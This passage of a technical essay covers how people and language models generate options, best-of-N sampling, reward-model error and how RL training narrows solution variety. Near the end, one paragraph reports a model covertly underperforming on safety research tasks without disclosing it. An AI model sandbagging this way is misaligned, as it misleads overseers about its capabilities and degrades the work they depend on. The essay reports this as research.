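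The largest experiment, with 295 business students, compared several ways of prompting a second attempt at listing objectives. Students told only to check their lists for anything missing added an average of 0.55 objectives, and four in five added none. Others first read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their important objectives, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little more thought. They added 2.77. Students given category headings as well as the warning added 3.56, though the extra gain could be chance. Higher targets helped further, and students who had to find at least nine more added 4.87. The students rated these additions about as important as the objectives they had listed first.

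The warning probably worked because it corrected a false belief. People who feel their list is complete have no reason to keep searching, and a polite request to double-check doesn't give them one.

These results concern objectives (things to achieve) rather than options (things to do). But a forgotten objective can harm both the search for options and the choice among them, because nobody looks for options that would achieve it and the selector doesn't mark down options that fail at it. Bond and colleagues distinguish objectives that matter in themselves, which mainly help people judge alternatives, from objectives that matter as a means to something else, which help people think of alternatives.

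*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) builds a method on this. A person lists the objectives first, then uses each one as a prompt to think of actions that might achieve it. A hospital manager preparing for a power cut might think only of buying a bigger generator. With the objective "have fewer patients who depend on power" on the list, the manager would also think of moving some patients elsewhere beforehand. The general strategies that helped the Oklahoma students worked in much the same way, since "use the existing space better" is an objective. In both lines of research, general prompts helped more than specific examples. An objective left off the list can't be used as a prompt, so it makes sense to work on the list first.

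### The weird alternative

People can make the same omission when they predict what someone or something else will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes a case of this in *Missing the weird alternative*. Suppose an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever action best achieves a stated goal, is given the goal of producing smiles. Someone judging whether this is safe will think of jokes, good news and cures for diseases, and may conclude that the goal is harmless. They never consider that the optimizer might satisfy the goal far better by filling the world with microscopic smiling faces.

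Yudkowsky's explanation is that when people search for ways to produce smiles, they look for ways they themselves would like. The optimizer has no such preference, so its search can include options that theirs leaves out. This fits the evidence on stored values, since some of Morris and colleagues' participants thought of a dinner they liked even when asked to name the one they would least want. The argument is about the person making the prediction. It implies that failing to think of a harmful option is poor evidence that none exists, but it does not show that any particular system would choose the weird option.

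One of the Oklahoma experiments comes close to testing this kind of prediction. Participants read that guerrillas had seized a French embassy and its staff, and listed five things that the French government was likely to do. Each participant played a guerrilla, a hostage or an adviser to the French president. Gettys reports that the roles made little difference overall, except that everyone playing a guerrilla listed at least one military action, while some people in the other roles listed none. But pretending to be a hostage is a weak substitute for having different preferences, and everyone in the study was predicting the behaviour of other humans, who are considerably easier to predict than an optimizer with an unfamiliar goal would be.

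## How many draws a language model needs

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so a system can keep drawing answers until one is acceptable. The number of draws needed depends mainly on p, the probability that a single draw is acceptable.

If the draws are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives the formula mentioned earlier:

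Pr(at least one acceptable answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Setting this equal to a target t and solving for N gives the number of draws:

N = ln(1 − t) / ln(1 − p)

When p, the chance that a single draw is acceptable, is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. A 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable answer therefore takes about 3/p draws, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p. If one answer in a thousand is acceptable, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 draws.

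| p | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Many systems consider far fewer candidates than this. The network agent and the robot described earlier each choose from five. If those five were independent draws, p would have to be at least 45% for a 95% chance of coverage. An option that the model proposes one time in twenty would be missing from 77% of such sets.

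### Why average success rates mislead

Developers often know only a model's average success rate over many prompts, which can overstate how many prompts a given number of draws will cover. Suppose a model has p = 0.1 on half of its prompts and p = 0.0001 on the other half, perhaps because its training favoured other answers there. With 100 draws per prompt, it covers nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second, or about 50% of all prompts. A model with the average p, about 0.05, on every prompt would cover about 99%.

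Planning from the average makes the mistake worse. The mixed model needs about 23,000 draws per prompt to reach 95% coverage, because it has to cover 90% of the hard half, but an estimate based on the average would be only 59.

Whenever p varies between prompts, calculating coverage from the average p gives too high a figure. With 100 draws, raising p from 0 to 0.05 adds 99 percentage points of coverage, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 adds less than one. The coverage gained on easy prompts therefore can't make up for the coverage lost on hard ones.

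The same gap appears in real data. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B succeeded on 0.02% of single attempts and solved 7.1% of the problems within 10,000 attempts. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of success per attempt, the model would have solved 86% of them. On a set of maths problems, the even smaller Pythia-160M succeeded on 0.27% of single attempts and solved 57% of the problems within 10,000 attempts, where a uniform chance of success would have given practically 100%.

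Their best-known result concerns SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Newer models solve many more tasks in the first few attempts, so further attempts can help less. For example, GPT-5.4 nano gained almost nothing from a second set of eight attempts in the tests described earlier, so p must have been very low or zero for most of the tasks it still failed.

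Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the curves rise so slowly. On any single problem, each draw multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one draw succeeds. They confirmed this on Pythia models' attempts at 128 maths problems. But a model soon solves the problems with a high p, so after many draws nearly all the unsolved ones have a very low p, and the average improves only as fast as the model solves those.

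A simple case shows how large the difference is. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that N draws all fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1)

Halving the unsolved share then takes twice as many draws, whereas on a single problem a fixed number of extra draws halves the chance of failure. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to N⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many draws. The converse of their result also holds under mild conditions.

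Predicting coverage at large N therefore requires knowing how p varies among the hardest prompts. Researchers have often made this prediction by extending a straight line fitted to the early part of the curve on logarithmic scales. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be very inaccurate, partly because the early part of the curve may not yet follow the later pattern. The paper's method assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the distribution to the number of successes on each prompt, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over it. It also draws most of its samples on the hardest prompts, because at large N coverage is almost the same whether an easy prompt has a p of 0.25 or 0.75.

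They compared the predictions with results from 10,000 real samples per problem, and their method matched those results far better than earlier methods did. But it has a limitation that matters for safety. A beta distribution gives zero probability to p = 0 exactly, so the predicted coverage always approaches 100% with enough samples, even if the model can never solve some of the problems.

### Rare answers and imperfect scores

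The sampling formula counts a success as soon as an acceptable answer is in the pool, but a real selector still has to find that answer, usually with a scoring model that makes mistakes. When Brown and colleagues raised N from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest improvement from the selectors they tried, which included majority voting and scoring models, was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the extra coverage may have been luck, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning.

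Huang and colleagues worked out how rarity and scoring errors combine. They compare a system with a good policy, which is a hypothetical model that gives high-quality answers. Their coverage coefficient is the expected ratio between the two models' probabilities:

C = E[π*(y) / π(y)], with y drawn from π*

Here π*(y) is the probability that the good policy gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the sampled model gives it. If the two models are identical, C is 1. If the good policy always gives one particular answer and the sampled model gives it one time in a thousand, C is 1,000. C equals 1/p in this case, and also when several answers are acceptable and the good policy gives them in the same proportions as the sampled model. If the good policy ever gives an answer that the sampled model cannot produce, C is infinite.

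The analysis uses two more quantities. Regret is the true quality that the good policy achieves on average, minus the true quality that the system achieves. ε² is the scoring model's mean squared error, averaged over the answers that the sampled model normally gives. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and for any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible for that model, there is a worst case in which

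regret ≥ ¼√(C·ε²)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, so the scores are typically off by only 0.01. Worst-case regret is then at least 0.08 when C = 1,000 and at least 0.25 when C = 10,000. More draws can't remove this loss, because it comes from errors in the scoring model.

This is because rare answers hardly affect the average error. If an answer makes up a thousandth of the language model's output, misjudging its quality by 0.32 adds only about 0.0001 (0.32² × 0.001) to the scoring model's mean squared error. A scoring model can therefore do very well in ordinary tests and still badly misjudge the one unusual answer the situation calls for. The bound describes the worst case, however, and a particular scoring model may judge rare answers well.

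### Why more draws eventually hurt

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The limit applies once N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the good policy's. The second term rises, because a larger pool contains more unusual answers, on which the scoring model is least reliable.

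Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N·Fᴺ⁻¹, where F is the share of the model's draws that score no higher than that answer. This formula assumes that no two draws ever have the same score, and therefore that the model never repeats an answer. With N = 10, an answer that outscores 99% of draws becomes about nine times as likely as in a single draw, and an answer with the median score becomes about fifty times less likely. The multiplier can approach N, so a rare answer that the scoring model wrongly rates highly can become up to N times as common in the output.

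Suppose 10% of a model's answers are acceptable and score 0.9. One answer in a thousand is harmful, but the scoring model gives it 1.0. All other answers are useless and score 0. Best-of-N succeeds when the pool contains an acceptable answer and no harmful one, which has probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ. This probability peaks at about 95% with 44 draws, then falls to 90% at 100 draws and 37% at 1,000, even though a pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains about a hundred acceptable answers.

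Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They stored 512 answers from each of three models to 1,319 school maths problems. As N grew, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer who tracked only the scores would miss the decline. This agrees with the results from Huang and colleagues described earlier, although both groups used the same set of problems and similar scoring models.

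To choose N safely, a developer needs some evidence of true quality. Schweisthal and colleagues use a log with one real outcome per prompt, such as whether the answer solved the task. They draw extra answers to each prompt to estimate how the logged answer ranks. They then estimate how best-of-N would have performed, using a more general form of the multiplier above that allows for repeated answers. Their cautious rule picks, from several values of N, the one with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence. If the data support no improvement, it picks N = 1.

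This rule protects only average performance, and only relative to a single draw. It sets one N for all prompts, although the N at which extra draws begin to hurt can vary by prompt. The fallback is an ordinary answer from the model, and that answer may be unacceptable.

### More cautious selectors

Raising N in best-of-N helps to find rare answers but allows more damage from scoring errors. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best N, regret can shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the scoring error ε falls, while their lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. If the scoring error became a thousand times smaller, best-of-N's regret might become only a hundred times smaller. When answers are simply right or wrong, though, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

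Their alternative is pessimistic, meaning that it treats very high scores with caution. It draws N answers, scores them and gives each one the weight

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The developer sets β, and the algorithm computes the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1. Answers below the cutoff cannot be accepted. The algorithm then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw. An answer that scores slightly higher than another is therefore only slightly more likely to be returned, whereas best-of-N would always pick it over the other.

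In the example with the overrated harmful answer, C is 10 and ε² is 0.002, so the theory suggests a β of about √(ε²/C), or 0.014. With that β and enough draws, the algorithm returns an acceptable answer about 98% of the time, however large N becomes. With a β of 0.0001 or less and a very large N, it would return the harmful answer every time. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β their algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In practice a developer rarely knows C or ε², so they have to tune β, but they no longer have to tune N.

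Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N, with 8,192 draws, and the pessimistic algorithm on three sets of questions with four scoring models. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest scoring model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the pessimistic algorithm left it about the same (a gain of 0.9%, with a margin of 0.9). With the largest scoring model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm 12.4%. The setup favoured the pessimistic algorithm, because it used the best β while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. Even so, many differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong.

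One of them, Adam Block, later defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block read the earlier experiments as mostly favouring a well-tuned best-of-N. They also measure success differently, by how often the chosen answer beats another draw from the model. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. Too many draws still hurt, so they propose picking at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the draws. With 1,000 draws and M = 50, the system would choose one of the 20 highest-scoring answers. The guarantee for this method does not get worse as N grows, although someone still has to choose M.

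The better measure depends on the task. Win rates suit creative writing, where people can compare two answers but can't easily score either one. They are less suitable for safety, because a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as a single loss, and an answer can win even when both are unacceptable.

A third approach revises one answer repeatedly. QAlign, the method in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), picks a random position in the current answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the change in score. As the number of steps grows, the answers approach a fixed balance between high scores and what the model would normally write. Best-of-N instead moves further towards high scores with each increase in N. In the paper's tests on models with eight billion parameters, QAlign kept improving with more computation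 and outperformed best-of-N. It may also reach some rare answers sooner than fresh draws would, because it can keep a promising beginning. But it cannot produce an answer that the model never gives, because the model still writes every word.

### The coverage profile

The coverage coefficient C is an average, so a few answers that the sampled model rarely gives can dominate it. Suppose a good policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, while the sampled model gives A 90% of the time and B only 0.1%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for A and 100 for B, so C is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9. From C alone, a reader can't tell that 90% of the good policy's answers are easy to draw from the sampled model and 10% are very hard.

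Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep this information in what they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = Pr[π*(y)/π(y) ≥ N], with y drawn from π*

This is the share of the good policy's answers that the sampled model gives at least N times less often than the good policy does. In the example it is 10% for N above 1 and up to 100, and zero for larger N. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

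Two theorems connect the profile to best-of-N when the selector can score answers perfectly. Under the sufficiency theorem, if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·ln(1/δ), best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most Cov_M + δ. With M = 100 and δ = 0.01, 922 draws are enough to come within Cov₁₀₀ plus one percentage point of the good policy.

The necessity result is that for any N of at least 2, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at least half of Cov₂ₙ. To prove it, take all the answers that the model gives at least 2N times less often than the good policy does, and suppose that only these are acceptable. If the good policy gives one of them with probability q, the model does so with probability at most q/2N. The chance that N draws include one is then at most N × q/2N = q/2, so best-of-N falls short by at least q/2. For example, if a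 fifth of the good policy's answers are at least 200 times rarer under the model, best-of-100 falls short by at least ten percentage points on some task, though it may do perfectly well on others.

Developers usually track a model's training by its prediction loss, which measures how well the model predicts its training text, averaged over all examples. The coverage profile instead measures the rare cases in which the model gives far too little probability to a good answer. A model can therefore lower its average loss by improving on common examples while getting worse on rare ones.

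Chen and colleagues showed this with a small model that learned to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the examples the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The graph determined which rule applied, but in a way too complicated for the model to learn. During training, the model's measured distance from the correct distribution, which falls with the loss, kept shrinking, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse as the model moved towards the common rule and stopped following the rare one.

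In a simplified example, one rule applies in 90% of cases and a rare rule applies in the rest, but the model cannot tell which case it is in. It follows the common rule with probability q. At q = 0.5, the average loss is 0.69, and five draws include the path for the rare rule 97% of the time. Training raises q to 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.33, but five draws then include the rare path only 41% of the time. The training has worked correctly, since q = 0.9 is the best possible prediction for a model that can't tell the two cases apart.

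A low loss guarantees only a little about coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most D/(ln N − 1), where D is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If D is 1, this limits Cov₁₀₀₀ to 17%. To bring the limit down to 1%, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴. However, the main results of *The Coverage Principle* show that ordinary training often produces a much better coverage profile than the loss suggests, especially for long answers, where the loss adds up over every word.

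The profile is hard to calculate in practice because it requires the good policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown. It also counts each exact wording as a separate answer, so a model that tends to use different phrasing can look worse than it is.

### What the theorems assume

The sampling formula and the two theorems about the coverage profile assume that the system can recognize an acceptable answer. A proof checker can often do this in mathematics, and a set of tests comes close in programming. Elsewhere the assumption may fail even with a very large pool. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which the pool contains a good answer, but one kind of system is not guaranteed to find it. That system learns to label answers as good or bad from training data alone, then picks one that it labels good. A strategy that also learns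 from the new samples succeeds in the same example. Learning graded scores from the training data might work too, but the paper leaves that open.

The check may also be incomplete. In the earlier example, the database migration that silently drops a rule would pass a test that doesn't cover that rule. A developer who used that test to estimate p would overestimate it and draw too few candidates.

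The formula also assumes independent draws. Separate answers to the same prompt, from the same model with the same settings, satisfy this. A list of five plans in a single answer does not, because each plan depends on the ones before it. The later plans may differ from the earlier ones more than independent draws would, or they may repeat the same idea, so the formula's estimate could be too low or too high. Systems that revise an answer after criticism or error messages also break the assumption, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude them from their predictions.

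Independent draws can still share a mistake made earlier in the process. Suppose another program summarizes each request before the model sees it, and in 5% of cases the summary leaves out a fact the model needs to find an acceptable answer. More draws from the same summary cannot raise coverage above 95%.

Finally, p has to be greater than zero. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise describes such methods as starting with a model that can produce high-quality answers by chance. Brown and colleagues found that all eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Those failures put an upper limit on p but do not show that it is zero.

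Whether p is zero or just tiny often doesn't matter in practice. If p were 10⁻³⁰, unlimited sampling would eventually succeed, but a system that drew a billion answers per second would need about 100 trillion years for a 95% chance of success.

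## How training narrows what a model proposes, and what widens it

Training affects the probability that a single draw from a model is acceptable. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text, and this model can continue a given passage in many different ways. They then train it on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. This later training usually improves the typical answer, but it can make good, unusual answers much rarer.

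### A preference for the familiar

In preference training, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people choose the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers, the model learns to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this human preference typicality bias. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, they found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to score higher for helpfulness.

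They describe a rating as the sum of true quality and a bonus for typicality:

rating = true quality + α·ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training typically seeks high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of that training gives each answer a probability proportional to

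π(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any bias makes γ larger than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose the base model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and γ is 3. After training, it gives them about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4% of the time. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the third answer at least once rises from 29 to about 730.

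Training can preserve an unusual answer if raters see that it is much better than the familiar ones, because the difference in quality then outweighs their bias toward familiarity. The risk of losing an option is probably greatest when its advantage is hard to see in the text, as with a precaution against a rare accident.

Typicality bias explains only part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model to continue poems, and measured how much the results differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training, so the larger drop came before the model had learned from any preferences. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that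 training on examples can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the data.

### One update of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with checkable problems, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the central calculation:

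advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

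If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the scores contribute nothing to the update. Some versions of the method also penalize moving away from the starting model. This penalty can still change the model slightly, but it contains no information about which answers are good.

If a model gives an acceptable answer with a probability of one in a thousand, about 99.2% of groups of eight sampled answers will not include it. If training visits the question ten times, the chance that the answer appears at least once is under 8%. Groups without a useful comparison are also common in practice. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight to train a model to predict which position a person would take in an online discussion.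 Scores differed within only 44.0% of groups during the first 50 steps and 40.3% during the last 50.

A rare correct answer can also lose out when the model already gives another correct answer more often. Suppose it gives correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 1% of the time. Both get the same score, but A appears in about 94% of groups of eight sampled answers and B in about 8%, so training reinforces A far more often. This makes A more common, so it gets reinforced even more. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that, in an idealized model, one answer ends up with nearly all the probability.

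An answer that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement. Its probability can still change, because the model uses the same weights for every question, and training on one question affects its answers to others. Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions is about how large this indirect effect can be.

### How much variety models lose

D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure variety without counting rewordings as new answers. It is a set of problems in which a program can identify each distinct solution, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, or writing a Python program that meets a specification. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem using three reinforcement learning methods, and variety among the correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case,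 the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

They also tested seven commercial and large open models. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in 1,024 attempts, eight for each of 128 problems, but the eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On the Python problems, which have several hundred distinct solutions on average, 512 attempts found between one and four. These tests used only the finished models, so they do not show which stage of training made the models repetitive.

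Repeating an acceptable answer is not a coverage failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol's coverage on the graphs was complete. Repetition becomes a coverage failure when the usual answer is unacceptable for a reason the checker does not measure. If one colour turns out to be unsafe but the program accepts every colouring, a model that always uses that colour will never propose a safe colouring.

Narrowing can also reduce the number of problems a model solves at all. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A separate program listed every valid solution, so they could check which ones the model found.

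| Stage of training | Single answer correct | At least one of 256 correct | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training at first improved both single-answer accuracy and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct, partly because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in the required format. After step 50, single-answer accuracy kept rising, but coverage fell by about a third. The later version is therefore better for a developer who can draw only one answer per problem, but the version from around step 50 is better for one who can draw 256 and check them all.

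Zhou and Li then looked for where in the answer the missing solutions were lost. The late model reached a valid solution through first moves it seldom made in only 1.8% of attempts. When they wrote the first number and operation for it, the rate rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same help. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

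Similarly, people can fail to think of an action but accept it once a colleague suggests it. The help the model received was unusually good, however, because it came from a program that already had information about which first moves could succeed. Asking the model to try other methods did not recover the lost variety.

A model can also withhold an answer it could have given. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A poor set of proposals therefore does not always show the best a model can do.

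### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. The usual test compares a base model with its trained version when both have many attempts. If the base model catches up, the training has mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needs.

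*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

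One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths questions that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of them, though the sample was small and the questions were fairly easy. Their programming results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

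Better evidence of expansion comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch on single-step rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more text than the model was allowed to write, so it needed shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

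Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check how the model did this. It first became more reliable at single steps, then began to combine several into one valid move. These combined moves became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have missed much of the improvement. The training problems did not include the two hardest levels. The model learned the moves on easier problems, where some attempts succeeded, and reused them on harder ones. This gives a way around the group of eight failures, as long as easier problems exist that call for the same moves.

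Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result on simplifying logical circuits. If a system draws only five candidates, it makes little difference whether the original model could never have found such solutions or would have found them extremely rarely.

The evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On maths problems, which the training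 did not include, the trained agent gained three and lost three. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches for the same training questions, solved only 73 of the 100 search questions, and its difference from the reinforcement-trained agent is less likely to be chance.

Cai and colleagues dealt with the all-failure group directly. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models and three sets of maths problems, the average share solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.5.

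The models trained with teacher help solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed. They also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, so even this method lost some options. Because the teacher supplied solutions, the result does not show that reinforcement learning can find them without a teacher. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can go beyond its original range by learning from a stronger model's reasoning.

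Two controlled studies suggest why the results differ. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning helps a model solve more problems within 128 attempts only when earlier training has left room for improvement and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can already do. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning builds new combinations of skills only if the model already has the separate skills. Yue and colleagues found no expansion on standard maths and programming problems, which earlier training covers heavily.

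The disagreement therefore comes partly from researchers' choice of problems. Reinforcement learning can add solutions, but not reliably, and it can remove others at the same time. A safe action that suits only a rare emergency seems unlikely to be added this way unless developers deliberately include practice cases in which it is the right answer. None of these experiments tested such actions. The theory is also less complete than for best-of-N, since Chen and colleagues describe the role of the original model's coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood.

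### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to widen the range of a model's proposals is to change the request. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowly trained model will give its most typical joke when asked for one, but its most typical set of jokes when asked for several with probabilities, and that set can be about as varied as the base model's jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a stated probability below some limit, such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

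In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did. When the 70-billion-parameter model continued poems, the method kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, whereas single requests kept under a quarter. Asking for several answers at once somewhat lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by another language model, though less in larger models.

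Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state", to test whether the extra answers were correct. Verbalized sampling found more of the valid answers than the other methods, and nearly all of its answers were correct. But recalling another state is much easier than thinking of another safe way to run a plant.

Stating the probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. Human judges rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Pairs from single requests averaged 1.83, pairs from a plain list 2.93, and pairs from verbalized sampling 3.01. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, a larger gap between the plain list and verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on simple questions against a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o found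 92.8% of the valid ones after the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

A wider set also gives the selector more to sort through, and in Zhao and colleagues' stance task it did not raise accuracy.

### Training that keeps more solutions

Developers can also reward variety during training, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. DivPO picks answers that are both good and rare for the model to learn from, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Rewarding novelty requires a reliable test of quality, because harmful answers can be novel too.

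d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid rewarding novelty itself. The first time their model finds a new kind of correct solution, they store one example. Training then returns to all the stored examples equally, so a solution that the model found once gets as much of this extra practice as one it found a thousand times. This breaks the cycle in which common answers receive most of the reinforcement.

A model with half a billion parameters trained with Re:Max, one version of this method, solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than with a standard reinforcement learning method, and used 1.9 times as many kinds of solution. Other methods for increasing variety mostly helped on one or two kinds of problem. A program had checked every counted solution, so the additional solutions were all correct by its standard.

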